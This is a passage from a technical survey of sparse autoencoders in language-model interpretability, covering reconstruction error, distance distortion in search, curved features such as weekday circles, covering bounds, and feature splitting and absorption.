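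To measure the encoder's share of the error in a real autoencoder, one would keep the dictionary and sparsity level fixed and search for a better code for each input. The encoder would account for any error this removed. The remaining error would come from the dictionary and the sparsity limit, and could shrink if more latents were active or if training found better atoms.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, note that the L1 penalty is a convenient substitute for counting active latents, and that it can leave more of them active than a given reconstruction error requires. An autoencoder may therefore appear to need many active latents when training with a different penalty would have produced a sparser code with the same error. Penalties closer to a true count are harder to optimise, because training can settle in more poor local minima.

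### What good reconstruction guarantees

Bhalla and colleagues respond to criticisms of sparse autoencoders by arguing that good reconstruction necessarily preserves the geometry of the embeddings. They think the important question is whether the code organises that geometry in a useful and interpretable way. They are especially interested in concepts that vary along curves and surfaces, such as the days of the week.

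If every reconstruction equals its embedding, all distances between reconstructions are correct, and the codes contain everything needed to compute them. Distances measured directly between codes can still be wrong. The two nearly parallel atoms reconstruct both of their inputs perfectly, but the codes are seven times too far apart.

Even the distance between two reconstructions can differ from the distance between their embeddings by up to the sum of the two error lengths. If embeddings are typically at distance 1 from the mean, an FVU of 0.1 corresponds to an error length of about 0.32 per embedding, so a distance can be wrong by as much as 0.63. Two embeddings at distance 1 from the mean are 0.63 apart if their directions from the mean have a cosine of 0.8, so this bound allows them to have the same reconstruction.

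The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries have an FVU of up to 0.35, so a distance could be wrong by as much as 1.18, while two unrelated embeddings are typically 1.41 apart. That error is the worst case. Similar inputs often activate the same latents and have similar errors, which largely cancel when we subtract one reconstruction from the other. But a small detail that distinguishes two close neighbours may have no active latent, and then it is missing from both reconstructions.

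### Comparing shapes and neighbourhoods

Procrustes disparity is a score for comparing whole sets of distances, given two sets of points that correspond one to one. To calculate it, researchers shift and rotate one set to fit the other as closely as possible, usually after scaling both to the same overall size, and add up the squared distances between corresponding points. The score is 0 if the sets have the same shape and approaches 1 if rotation cannot match them at all. Because large distances dominate the sum, two close neighbours can swap places with little effect on the score.

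CKNNA compares how two representations arrange neighbouring inputs. It starts with the centred dot products between all pairs of inputs in each representation. It keeps only pairs in which one input is among the other's k nearest neighbours in both representations (k here is the number of neighbours, not of active latents). Then it compares the remaining dot products, much as a correlation would. A rotation of the full embedding scores 1. A low score for a code could mean that detail is missing or that the atoms overlap, since CKNNA uses plain dot products. Scoring the reconstructions as well would help tell these apart.

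*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Procrustes disparity to study trained sparse autoencoders for three language models. The dictionaries had 32,768 latents for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B, giving expansion factors of about 43, 64 and 28 respectively. The inputs were short prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements, such as "January starts the year."

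Sun and colleagues normalised the embeddings and the codes, then reduced each to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed mainly to keep neighbours together. They divided each set into clusters, estimated the intrinsic dimension within the clusters, and computed the Procrustes disparity between the cluster centres of the embeddings and those of the codes.

| Model and concept | Clusters, embeddings to codes | Average intrinsic dimension, embeddings to codes | Procrustes disparity |
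|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, months | 22 to 18 | 3.01 to 3.25 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Small, weekdays | 9 to 9 | 3.29 to 3.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 Small, elements | 27 to 23 | 2.58 to 2.86 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-70M, months | 18 to 17 | 3.01 to 3.15 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-70M, weekdays | 6 to 8 | 3.32 to 3.81 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70M, elements | 22 to 26 | 3.19 to 2.62 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, months | 21 to 18 | 2.77 to 3.00 | 0.40 |
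| Gemma-2-2B, weekdays | 8 to 6 | 3.80 to 4.24 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B, elements | 23 to 22 | 2.89 to 3.13 | 0.53 |

Sun and colleagues write that the intrinsic dimension rose in seven of the nine cases, but their table shows eight. The number of separate pieces within a cluster rose in seven cases, and the length of the shortest tree connecting the cluster centres fell in eight. The researchers conclude that sparse encoding adds dimensions within clusters, which helps to separate features, and compresses the overall arrangement.

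The experiment cannot show that width, or even the autoencoders, caused these changes. UMAP alters the distances in both sets before they are measured, and it runs separately on each set, so the tree lengths have no common scale. The clusters also come from separate runs, and comparing their centres makes sense only if the clusters correspond. In eight of the nine cases, even the number of clusters differs. Weekdays have the lowest disparities for all three models, but they also have the fewest clusters, and a rotation can match a few points more easily than many.

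Sun and colleagues ran no controls to measure how much change the procedure itself produces. A rotated copy of the embeddings has exactly the original distances, so any disparity it showed after UMAP and clustering would be an artefact. A non-sparse linear expansion to 32,768 dimensions would show the effect of width without sparsity. The three autoencoders also differ in model, width and sparsity at once, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the regularisation that makes the codes sparse. The definition of intrinsic dimension is also unclear, because their appendix defines it as a count of directions with enough variance, while their algorithm estimates it from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours.

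Two further experiments have similar problems. In one, Sun and colleagues added noise to the embeddings and found that the codes spanned more dimensions. They interpret this as evidence that the codes lie on several surfaces of different dimension, but noise tends to make any set of vectors span more dimensions.

In the other, they moved clusters of codes apart and the reconstruction error fell. For months in GPT-2 Small, it fell from 58.1 at the smallest step size to 48.7 at the largest. They conclude that greater separation causes better reconstruction. However, reconstruction error made up almost all of the loss that the procedure was minimising, so the separation may have been a by-product of reducing that error.

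### Search with reconstructed embeddings

Search is a more practical test because it depends on which documents are closest to a query. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings that the search model SimLM produced for about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. They kept the expansion factor at 32 and varied the average number of active latents. Then they searched with the reconstructions in place of the original embeddings.

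| Active latents | FVU | MRR@10 | Recall in the first 1,000 results | Rank correlation with SimLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0 | 0.411 | 0.986 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

MRR@10 is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the first ten. Recall is the share of relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results. The rank correlations come from a separate set of 2019 queries.

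With 32 active latents, recall fell by about 2%, while MRR@10 fell by about 20%. Relevant passages usually stayed fairly close to the query but often dropped out of the top ranks. The worst-case calculation would lead us to expect this, because errors of this size matter most when distinguishing close neighbours. Rank correlation can stay high despite this damage because it is calculated over the whole list of results.

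The width was the same in every run, so the improvement from 32 to 128 active latents comes from relaxing the sparsity limit. Relaxing it also made the latents less interpretable. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated a latent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Accuracy fell from 86% with 32 active latents to 76% with 128.

### Search with the codes themselves

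Park and colleagues also searched with the codes directly. They used a formula from keyword search that gives more weight to rare latents and limits the influence of very large values. The smaller of two versions had an MRR@10 of 0.343 and the larger 0.368, close to the 0.371 of the best reconstructions. With suitable weights, comparing codes may therefore reduce search quality only slightly more than reconstruction does. The comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap between atoms, though, because the formula also changes how much each latent counts.

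Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, compared two kinds of sparse code for NV-Embed-V2, a text embedding model with 4,096 dimensions. One came from a plain sparse autoencoder. For the other, called contrastive sparse representation, the loss also rewarded a code for having a larger dot product with itself than with the codes of other inputs. Both had 32 active latents. On three search benchmarks they had these scores for NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

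| Benchmark | Original embeddings | Plain sparse autoencoder | With contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA2018 | 62.65 | 49.18 | 57.54 |
| NFCorpus | 43.97 | 35.14 | 38.06 |
| SciFact | 77.93 | 66.04 | 71.17 |

On FiQA2018, contrastive training recovered about 62% of what the plain autoencoder had lost, with the same number of active latents. Much of the loss was therefore not due to the sparsity limit alone. Reconstruction training rewards a code for reproducing its own embedding, but not directly for being close to the codes of similar inputs. The results do not show whether contrastive training restored the original neighbours or found others that suited the benchmark better, especially since Wen and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset.

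They also varied the sparsity level for a model that embeds images and captions in 512 dimensions. For one direction of search on the MS COCO dataset, the original embeddings had a recall of 74.4% in the first five results. A plain sparse autoencoder reached 71.2% with 256 active latents, 64.7% with 128 and 56.3% with 64. Contrastive training raised recall only slightly with 256 active latents, to 71.4%, but raised it to 62.8% with 64.

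Later systems have built on this kind of training. *PUMA* (2026) ranks images and text by the dot products of their codes, and adds training stages designed to preserve the original embeddings' rankings. Guo and colleagues give each token its own code with 32 active latents and train with relevance labels. Their best version averaged 53.4 over fourteen search benchmarks, compared with 49.6 for PLAID, which compares dense token embeddings. Sparse codes can therefore support good search, but training on relevance labels rewards a system for departing from the original neighbours where they were poor matches.

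The same caution applies to *Explanations that Transfer*, in which Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) varied width and sparsity separately. They trained autoencoders on medical text with a loss that combined reconstruction and relevance labels. Their control was a code wider than the embedding, with as many active latents as the embedding has dimensions. On the medical dataset used for training, NDCG@10 was 53.1 for the original BGE embeddings and 61.9 for this control. The neighbours must have changed considerably to produce such a gain.

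On that dataset, codes with 128 or 256 active latents reached at least 94% of the control's score for all three embedding models, so sparsity lowered scores only modestly. On three other datasets with quite different texts, BGE codes with 256 active latents did as well as the control. Bouchacourt and Brison suggest that limiting the number of active latents reduces overfitting to the training data.

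The effect of width depended on sparsity. For the control, wider codes scored higher on the training dataset but not on the others, where narrower codes sometimes did better. For codes with 256 or fewer active latents, the narrowest dictionary was best or tied for best on every dataset.

Wen and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the width at fixed sparsity levels. They classified each ImageNet image by its nearest neighbour, using codes between 1 and 16 times as wide as the embedding. Accuracy rose until the codes were 4 times as wide and then fell, most sharply for the sparsest codes. They attribute the decline to latents that training leaves unused, so it need not mean that wider dictionaries inevitably distort distances.

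## How curved and multi-dimensional features are cut into many latents

The features discussed so far each have a single direction, so one latent could in principle represent each of them fully. Other features need two or more coordinates. In several language models, for example, the embeddings of the seven days of the week lie close to a circle, in calendar order. One coordinate is not enough to identify the day, because most of its values occur at two points on the circle. The two coordinates also depend on each other, so the plane cannot be split into two separate features, as it could if they represented unrelated properties.

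Each latent has only one atom, so an autoencoder must represent a circle either by combining several latents or by using different latents for different parts of it. The second approach can take up a large share of a wide dictionary.

### Circles and curves in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for multi-dimensional features and found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

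Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differ mainly in one quantity and examined the embeddings. Those for temperatures and ages lie along lines, those for years along a helix, and those for about 900 colours on a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. To test whether the model uses these shapes, the researchers moved an embedding in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. The probabilities of words such as "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

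Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, doubt that the positions between the days mean anything. They fitted a ring through the average embeddings of the seven days and moved an embedding around it at constant speed. When they did this in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In a late layer, it changed more smoothly, which may be why earlier experiments seemed to show a continuous circle.

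Time of day does not fill the gaps between weekdays either. In sentences that named an hour and a day, the hour shifted the embedding around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Of the variation between hours, 99.8% lay outside the weekday plane. The embeddings also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text, with little between them.

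If the days of the week are seven separate states, one latent per day describes them well. This case is like the three lines in a plane, where a code with one active entry needs more atoms than there are dimensions. The argument does not extend to temperature and colour, because they take intermediate values.

### The number of atoms a circle needs

Suppose a feature's values form a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and only one latent can be active at a time. If coefficients can be negative, each atom covers both directions along a line through the origin. With N evenly spaced atoms, every point is within 90/N degrees of the nearest line, so the largest error is sin(90°/N). If coefficients must be non-negative, achieving the same error takes twice as many atoms, because each covers only one direction.

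| Largest error, as a share of the radius | Signed atoms | Non-negative atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 32 |
| 1% | 158 | 315 |

If two signed latents can be active at once, two perpendicular atoms reproduce every point exactly. With non-negative values, three atoms 120 degrees apart are enough, because every point lies between two neighbouring atoms and needs only those two.

The table limits the error at the worst point. Limiting the average error takes far fewer atoms. On the circle, three signed or six non-negative atoms give an FVU of 0.087. Real autoencoders often have FVUs of 0.1 or more, so they can reach errors of this size without cutting a circle into dozens of pieces.

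Once the circle is cut up, the distances between codes no longer reflect the order of the points around it, although the decoder still reconstructs every point to within 10% of the radius. Neighbouring atoms among the 16 are about as close together as the two nearly parallel atoms in the earlier example, so inputs that lie on them also have codes 1.41 apart. With 32 non-negative atoms, inputs on opposite sides of the circle have codes no further apart than that.

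### A lower bound for features with more dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, generalise this count. They prove that the number of atoms N must satisfy

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((dᵢ − k)/k)

Here dᵢ is the number of dimensions of feature i, and k is the number of atoms that may be active together to represent it. The feature's values lie at distance t from the origin, and ε is the largest error allowed. C is a positive constant that depends on dᵢ, k and how much of the sphere of radius t the values cover. The bound holds for k smaller than dᵢ. Once k reaches dᵢ, dᵢ perpendicular atoms can reproduce the feature without error.

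The proof compares areas. Any k atoms span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points on the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band. The band's share of the sphere's area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(dᵢ − k). There are at most kNᵏ ways to choose up to k of the N atoms, and the bands for all these choices must together cover the feature's values. Nᵏ must therefore be at least a constant times (t/ε)^(dᵢ − k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

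For a circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so making the error ten times smaller requires about ten times as many atoms, as in the table. For a sphere in three dimensions, the exponent is 2. Each signed atom covers only two small caps of the sphere, so keeping the error to 10% requires at least 200 atoms, and keeping it to 1% requires at least 20,000. Allowing two active atoms reduces the exponent for the sphere to 1/2.

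Several conditions limit how far this applies to real dictionaries. The k in the bound counts only the latents available to one feature, and an autoencoder with 64 active latents can use two for a circle unless many other features compete for them. The theorem also assumes that the values fill at least a patch of the sphere, which a helix does not do because it has only one degree of freedom. For a curve that stays away from the origin, the number of atoms grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many dimensions the curve bends through. Most of the documented examples are lines, circles and simple surfaces, so they do not show the exponential growth in dᵢ that Dalili and Mahdavi emphasise.

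The bound extends to embeddings in which s features are present at once if ε is replaced with ε + η + μst, where η is the largest noise length and μ is the largest cosine between directions of different features. With 15 features present and μ = 0.034, the last term alone is 0.51t. The ratio in the bound is then below 2, so the theorem guarantees very little.

### Why an L1 penalty favours extra atoms

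The covering bound gives the minimum number of atoms needed when few may be active, but it doesn't determine the kind of dictionary that training favors. Dalili and Mahdavi's second result concerns the L1 penalty, and it applies even when enough latents could be active to represent the feature exactly. Their loss uses half the squared error, which only changes the scale of λ.

Suppose the inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, the two atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 0.1. For the input (0.707, 0.707), the penalty shrinks each latent value by λ, so the best code is (0.607, 0.607). The residual, the part of the input missing from the reconstruction, is (0.1, 0.1). Every input whose coordinates both exceed 0.1 has this same residual. Its length is λ√2, or 0.141, whereas an atom pointing straight at the input would leave a residual of length λ.

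An unused atom can lower the loss whenever its dot product with the residual exceeds λ. For the diagonal atom (0.707, 0.707), the dot product is 0.141, so activating it lowers the loss. If the first two latent values stay fixed, the best value for the new latent is 0.041, and the loss falls by about 0.0009, which is enough for the proof. If all the values may change, the diagonal atom can replace the other two at this input, with a latent value of 0.9. The loss then falls from 0.131 to 0.095, mainly because the latent values add up to 0.9 instead of 1.21.

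Dalili and Mahdavi start with the true axes and one spare atom, which they rotate towards the diagonal. The expected loss stays constant until the atom is within 45 degrees of the diagonal and then falls, so the true axes do not minimise the loss. But on the flat part of the path, this feature provides no gradient to move the spare atom, so the theorem does not prove that training follows the path.

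They sketch an argument that repeating this step produces on the order of (t/λ)^(dᵢ − 1) atoms. For the circle with exact codes, we can calculate that the sum of the absolute latent values averages 1.27 with two evenly spaced signed atoms, 1.05 with four and 1.01 with eight, and can never fall below 1. Most of the reduction comes from the first few extra atoms, so even slight competition from other features could stop the process early.

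The proof makes several assumptions:

- Only one feature is present, and its values are spread evenly over a sphere of fixed radius.
- Latent values may be negative, and every input receives the best possible code, whereas a trained encoder may miss it.
- λ is small compared with t, and the dictionary has an atom that is not needed elsewhere.

The sign assumption has little effect on the result, because replacing the two signed atoms with four non-negative ones leaves the same residual in each quadrant. The result may depend heavily on the assumptions of a fixed radius and an ideal code.

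Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on a circle of fixed radius. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after the circle had taken up dozens of them. But when the distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders did not cut up the shapes, and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason is that the encoder makes each ReLU latent active on only one side of a straight boundary. This boundary cuts a fixed arc from a single circle, but when the radius varies, it cuts a wide arc at large radii and perhaps none at small ones.

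### Does the result apply to top-k training?

The L1 proof does not apply to the top-k rule, because the top-k loss does not penalize the size of latent values. If two latents can be active for each point on a circle, two atoms with signed latent values, or three with non-negative values, can reconstruct the circle with zero error, so adding more atoms cannot reduce the error further.

Top-k training can also favour extra atoms because all the features in an input share the k active latents. Representing a circle with one active latent instead of two leaves the other free for another feature, so cutting up the circle may reduce the total error when k is too low for the number of features present.

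Dalili and Mahdavi also fitted dictionaries of 256 atoms to a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions with 5% noise. Top-k dictionaries spread these shapes over many nearly parallel atoms, much as L1 dictionaries did, so the effect does not require an L1 penalty. However, the spare atoms had little else to represent in this experiment, so using them as near-duplicates had no downside. In a real dictionary, an extra atom used for a circle is unavailable to represent a rare feature.

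Michaud and colleagues model this competition by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1 + α) and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width of the dictionary. If β is smaller, more and more of the added latents go to common curved features, and the number of features found grows only as the width to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a dictionary 10,000 times wider would yield only 1,000 times as many features.

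In one simulation, a single curved feature wasted so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know the true values of α and β, and they leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, though their experiment with varying distances suggests that many may not.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curved feature:

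- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms represents every value of the feature. The group has no more atoms than the subspace containing the shape has dimensions.
- In shattering, each atom acts as a local detector for one part of the shape, with little overlap. A circle divided among 16 lines is an example.
- In dilution, several atoms are active for each value, and the active group changes gradually along the shape. The total number of atoms is much larger than capture would need.

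They call both shattering and dilution "tiling", and compare it with the brain's place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular area. Their theorem on ideal solvers assumes the dictionary already contains a compact group of atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi's result gives a reason why L1 training might not produce or keep such a dictionary.

Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic 128-dimensional embeddings to compare the three regimes on data where the correct answer was known. They used six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including line segments, circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each embedding was the sum of points from four of these 48 shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained top-k autoencoders with 512 atoms (an expansion factor of 4) and between 3 and 25 active latents.

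The capture score measures how well a few atoms reconstruct one shape's contribution to the embedding. For each shape, the procedure selects atoms one at a time by how much of that contribution their directions can explain, sets all other latents to zero, and compares the decoded result with the true contribution. The score was highest with about four active latents and lower with fewer or more. With fewer, the autoencoders spread each shape over unrelated groups of atoms, and with many more, several redundant atoms became active for each point.

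Even the best-scoring autoencoder does not capture the shapes completely. With four active latents for four shapes, it has an average of one per shape, and one latent cannot reproduce both coordinates of a point on a circle. Given the shapes' dimensions, exact capture would take about 10.5 active latents on average and at most 16.

The benchmark's embeddings also had enough dimensions for all 48 shapes, which need 126 of the 128 available. A standard encoder could therefore represent the shapes almost perfectly with 252 latents, using a pair for the two signs of each coordinate. Autoencoders with 16 or more active latents could implement this solution. But the top-k rule gives no benefit for using fewer than k latents, and Bhalla and colleagues added a loss term that revives dead latents, which discourages a solution that leaves the other 260 unused. The dilution at high k may therefore come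 partly from this training choice and the surplus width, and superposition is not needed to explain it.

### Tests on a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Adding latents to the group that represented a shape kept improving the reconstruction, even when the group had well over as many latents as the shape had dimensions. They conclude that these autoencoders dilute curved features.

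Individual latents responded to only part of a shape. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where much of this work was done, describes one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat, at opposite ends of the temperature line. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

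Some of these latents may not be fragments. The last digit and the decade are meaningful properties in their own right, and the model may represent them separately. The weekday sentences also varied in the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that time varies almost entirely outside the weekday plane, so some of the extra latents in the weekday group may represent time. The capture scores are averages over shapes and types of autoencoder, so they do not show whether the wider dictionaries diluted features more than the narrower ones.

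### Recovering groups from co-activation

If a curved feature is spread over many latents, it may be possible to find the group afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. For each input, they set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active latents a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

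where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j depend on each other once the state of every other latent is fixed, and it is zero if they are then independent.

Under capture, the latents in a group tend to be active together, so their couplings Jᵢⱼ are positive. Under shattering, when one latent is active the others are not, so the couplings are negative. Dilution produces couplings of both signs. A clustering algorithm therefore groups latents by the absolute value of their couplings. In the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true shapes most clearly when about 8 to 16 latents were active, a range that includes the average of 10.5 needed for exact capture.

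Bhalla and colleagues then compared five measures of similarity on nine latents from Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days and temperature. The two measures that separated the three groups best were the Ising couplings and the probability that one latent is active given that another is. The cosine between atoms did not separate them. Cosine can miss such groups because atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, and local detectors on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

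This comparison covers only nine latents, so it does not rule out cosine similarity in general. When many atoms cover a circle closely, each has a high cosine similarity with its neighbours, and a chain of neighbours connects the whole circle. Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 by clustering atoms with similar directions, even though the autoencoder had spread the days of the week over 9 atoms, the months over 16 and the years over 10.

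Dalili and Mahdavi also clustered atoms by direction and counted how many dimensions account for 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many atoms as dimensions for GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many for Mistral-7B. Perpendicular atoms would give a ratio of about 1.25, since about 80% of their dimensions account for 80% of their variance, so the redundancy is moderate by this measure.

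When Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method without labels to one autoencoder, it recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which covered uncertainty in scientific writing, such as measurement error. They still call this recovery unreliable, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern of co-activation less clear. Goodfire considers the approach inefficient and is developing other architectures. Dalili and Mahdavi propose giving each latent a small subspace instead of a single atom.

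### Destroyed geometry or scattered geometry?

These findings could mean either that sparse autoencoders destroy the geometry of curved features or that they preserve it but spread it over many latents, from which it can be recovered.

The second reading fits better for anyone who decodes the codes before using them, because a decoder can place every point of a finely divided circle close to its original position. Bhalla and colleagues also found that the latents of different autoencoders matched poorly one by one, but that the arrangement of inputs along a given curved feature was very similar across autoencoders. This suggests that the shape is more stable than the atoms that cover it.

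The first reading applies when someone compares codes directly or studies latents one at a time. Shattering makes neighbouring inputs look as different as distant ones. Dilution is milder because nearby inputs share some active latents. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that changing a single latent often steers a model poorly because it pushes the embedding off the curve.

The evidence for recovery is weaker than it looks from the pictures of recovered shapes. For days and colours, the clearest picture came from projecting the original embeddings onto the subspace spanned by three atoms. This shows that the atoms point in the right directions, but the positions in the picture come from the embeddings, not the code. Reconstructions from the three latents' values, which test the code, were less faithful.

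A dictionary needs spare atoms to divide a circle finely, so width makes this damage possible. Whether the damage occurs also depends on the sparsity rule, the encoder and how the feature's values vary. The synthetic benchmark varied only the number of active latents. Repeating it with 252 atoms and no term to revive dead latents would show how much of the dilution disappears when the dictionary is just wide enough.

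## Split, absorbed, duplicate and dead latents

A curved feature can take up many latents because no single direction describes it. A feature with a single direction can also take up many latents if it has more specific versions. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text. Wider dictionaries had separate latents for base64 digits and base64 letters. This is called feature splitting, where several more specific latents replace one latent as the dictionary widens.

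Critics of overcomplete dictionaries consider split latents, near-copies of other latents, and dead latents (which never or almost never activate) redundant. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate in some cases it would otherwise cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

### Why finer latents lower the loss

Suppose the embedding of every base64 token contains a base64 direction at strength 1. It also contains either a digit direction or a letter direction at strength 0.5, equally often, and the three directions are perpendicular. If all atoms have length 1 and we ignore shrinkage, three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

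| Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.06 |
| Base64, digit, letter | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Digit in base64, letter in base64 | 1 | 0 | 1.12 |

The two split latents reproduce every token exactly, with a smaller penalty and one fewer atom than the three separate latents. Top-k training also favours them because they use only one of the k active latents. Neither loss rewards learning a latent for base64 in general.

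The split atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are nearly duplicates in direction, although each carries a detail the other lacks. Splitting also distorts distances. A digit token and a letter token are 0.71 apart as embeddings but 1.58 apart as codes.

Splitting takes more latents when each latent represents a combination of two properties. To represent a word's first letter and its case, a dictionary needs 28 latents if letter and case have separate latents (26 letters and 2 cases), but 52 if each latent represents one letter in one case. Only a wide dictionary has enough latents for many splits like this.

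### Absorption and the L1 penalty

Suppose a general feature and a specific feature have perpendicular unit directions g and s, and the specific feature occurs only with the general one. For example, the general feature could be "starts with S" and the specific one the word "short". When both are present, the embedding is g + s. If each feature has its own latent, both latents take the value 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with a unit-length atom along g + s takes the value √2 ≈ 1.41, and the general latent can be 0. Both options reconstruct the embedding perfectly, so the single latent gives a lower loss.

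Absorption needs no extra latent. The specific latent's atom turns from the specific feature's direction s towards g + s, where g is the general feature's direction. The general latent's encoder row gains a negative component along s, which stops that latent from firing when s is present. A latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" then means "starts with S but isn't 'short'".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss. In their proof, the specific latent's atom is s + δg, and the general latent falls to 1 − δ when both features are present. As δ rises from 0 to 1, reconstruction stays perfect and the sum of the latent values falls steadily from 2 to 1. The sum falls below √2 because the merged atom becomes longer than 1, and their penalty ignores atom length. With atoms of length 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),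 which also falls as δ rises and reaches √2 at δ = 1. Each small step toward full absorption therefore lowers the loss, so training can reach it gradually.

They confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, each latent learned one of them. They then made one feature a special case of another. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The general latent did not activate when the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's atom pointed along the sum of the two features. The other two latents still represented their features correctly. This dictionary had far fewer atoms than dimensions, so neither superposition nor expansion caused the absorption.

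Absorption was only partial when the general feature varied in strength or did not always accompany the specific one. In the first case, a merged atom could not always supply the right amount of the general feature, so the general latent stayed weakly active and made up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent had a value of 1.27 and the general latent 0.22. In the second case, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent had a value of 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1 when its feature occurred alone.

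### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letter of a token, a feature whose correct value they knew for every input. They used Gemma-2-2B and the public Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents (expansion factors of roughly 7 and 28). For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and compared its accuracy with that of the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe. No autoencoder matched the probes.

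One latent in layer 3 responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. However, the "short" latent was about five times as active on this token as the first latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

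Setting this latent to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. After the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's atom, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed part of the atom.

To measure how common this was, they identified the main latents for each letter, allowing for splits. They then took the tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest and its atom pointed at least slightly in the probe direction. The absorption rate is the fraction of all correctly classified tokens that were absorbed.

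The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. The researchers also found absorption in L1 and top-k autoencoders for two other small models, and concluded that tuning width and sparsity would not remove it. The toy experiment suggests why width affects absorption in real dictionaries even though it doesn't cause it. A wider dictionary has latents for more individual words, and each can absorb part of a general feature.

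The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent stays weakly active. The researchers also chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and the method doesn't work beyond layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token.

In the same experiment, one autoencoder had separate latents for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". This split is harmless because the two latents can be combined to detect the letter in either case. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be spread over many word latents. A latent for a dangerous behaviour could look reliable on the examples that activate it most and still miss some cases.

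### Features that an optimal dictionary keeps whole

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) argues that splitting and absorption follow from the same property of the loss. He studies which latents can coexist at a local minimum of the loss for an ideal dictionary with atoms of length 1, an L1 penalty, and the best nonnegative code for every input.

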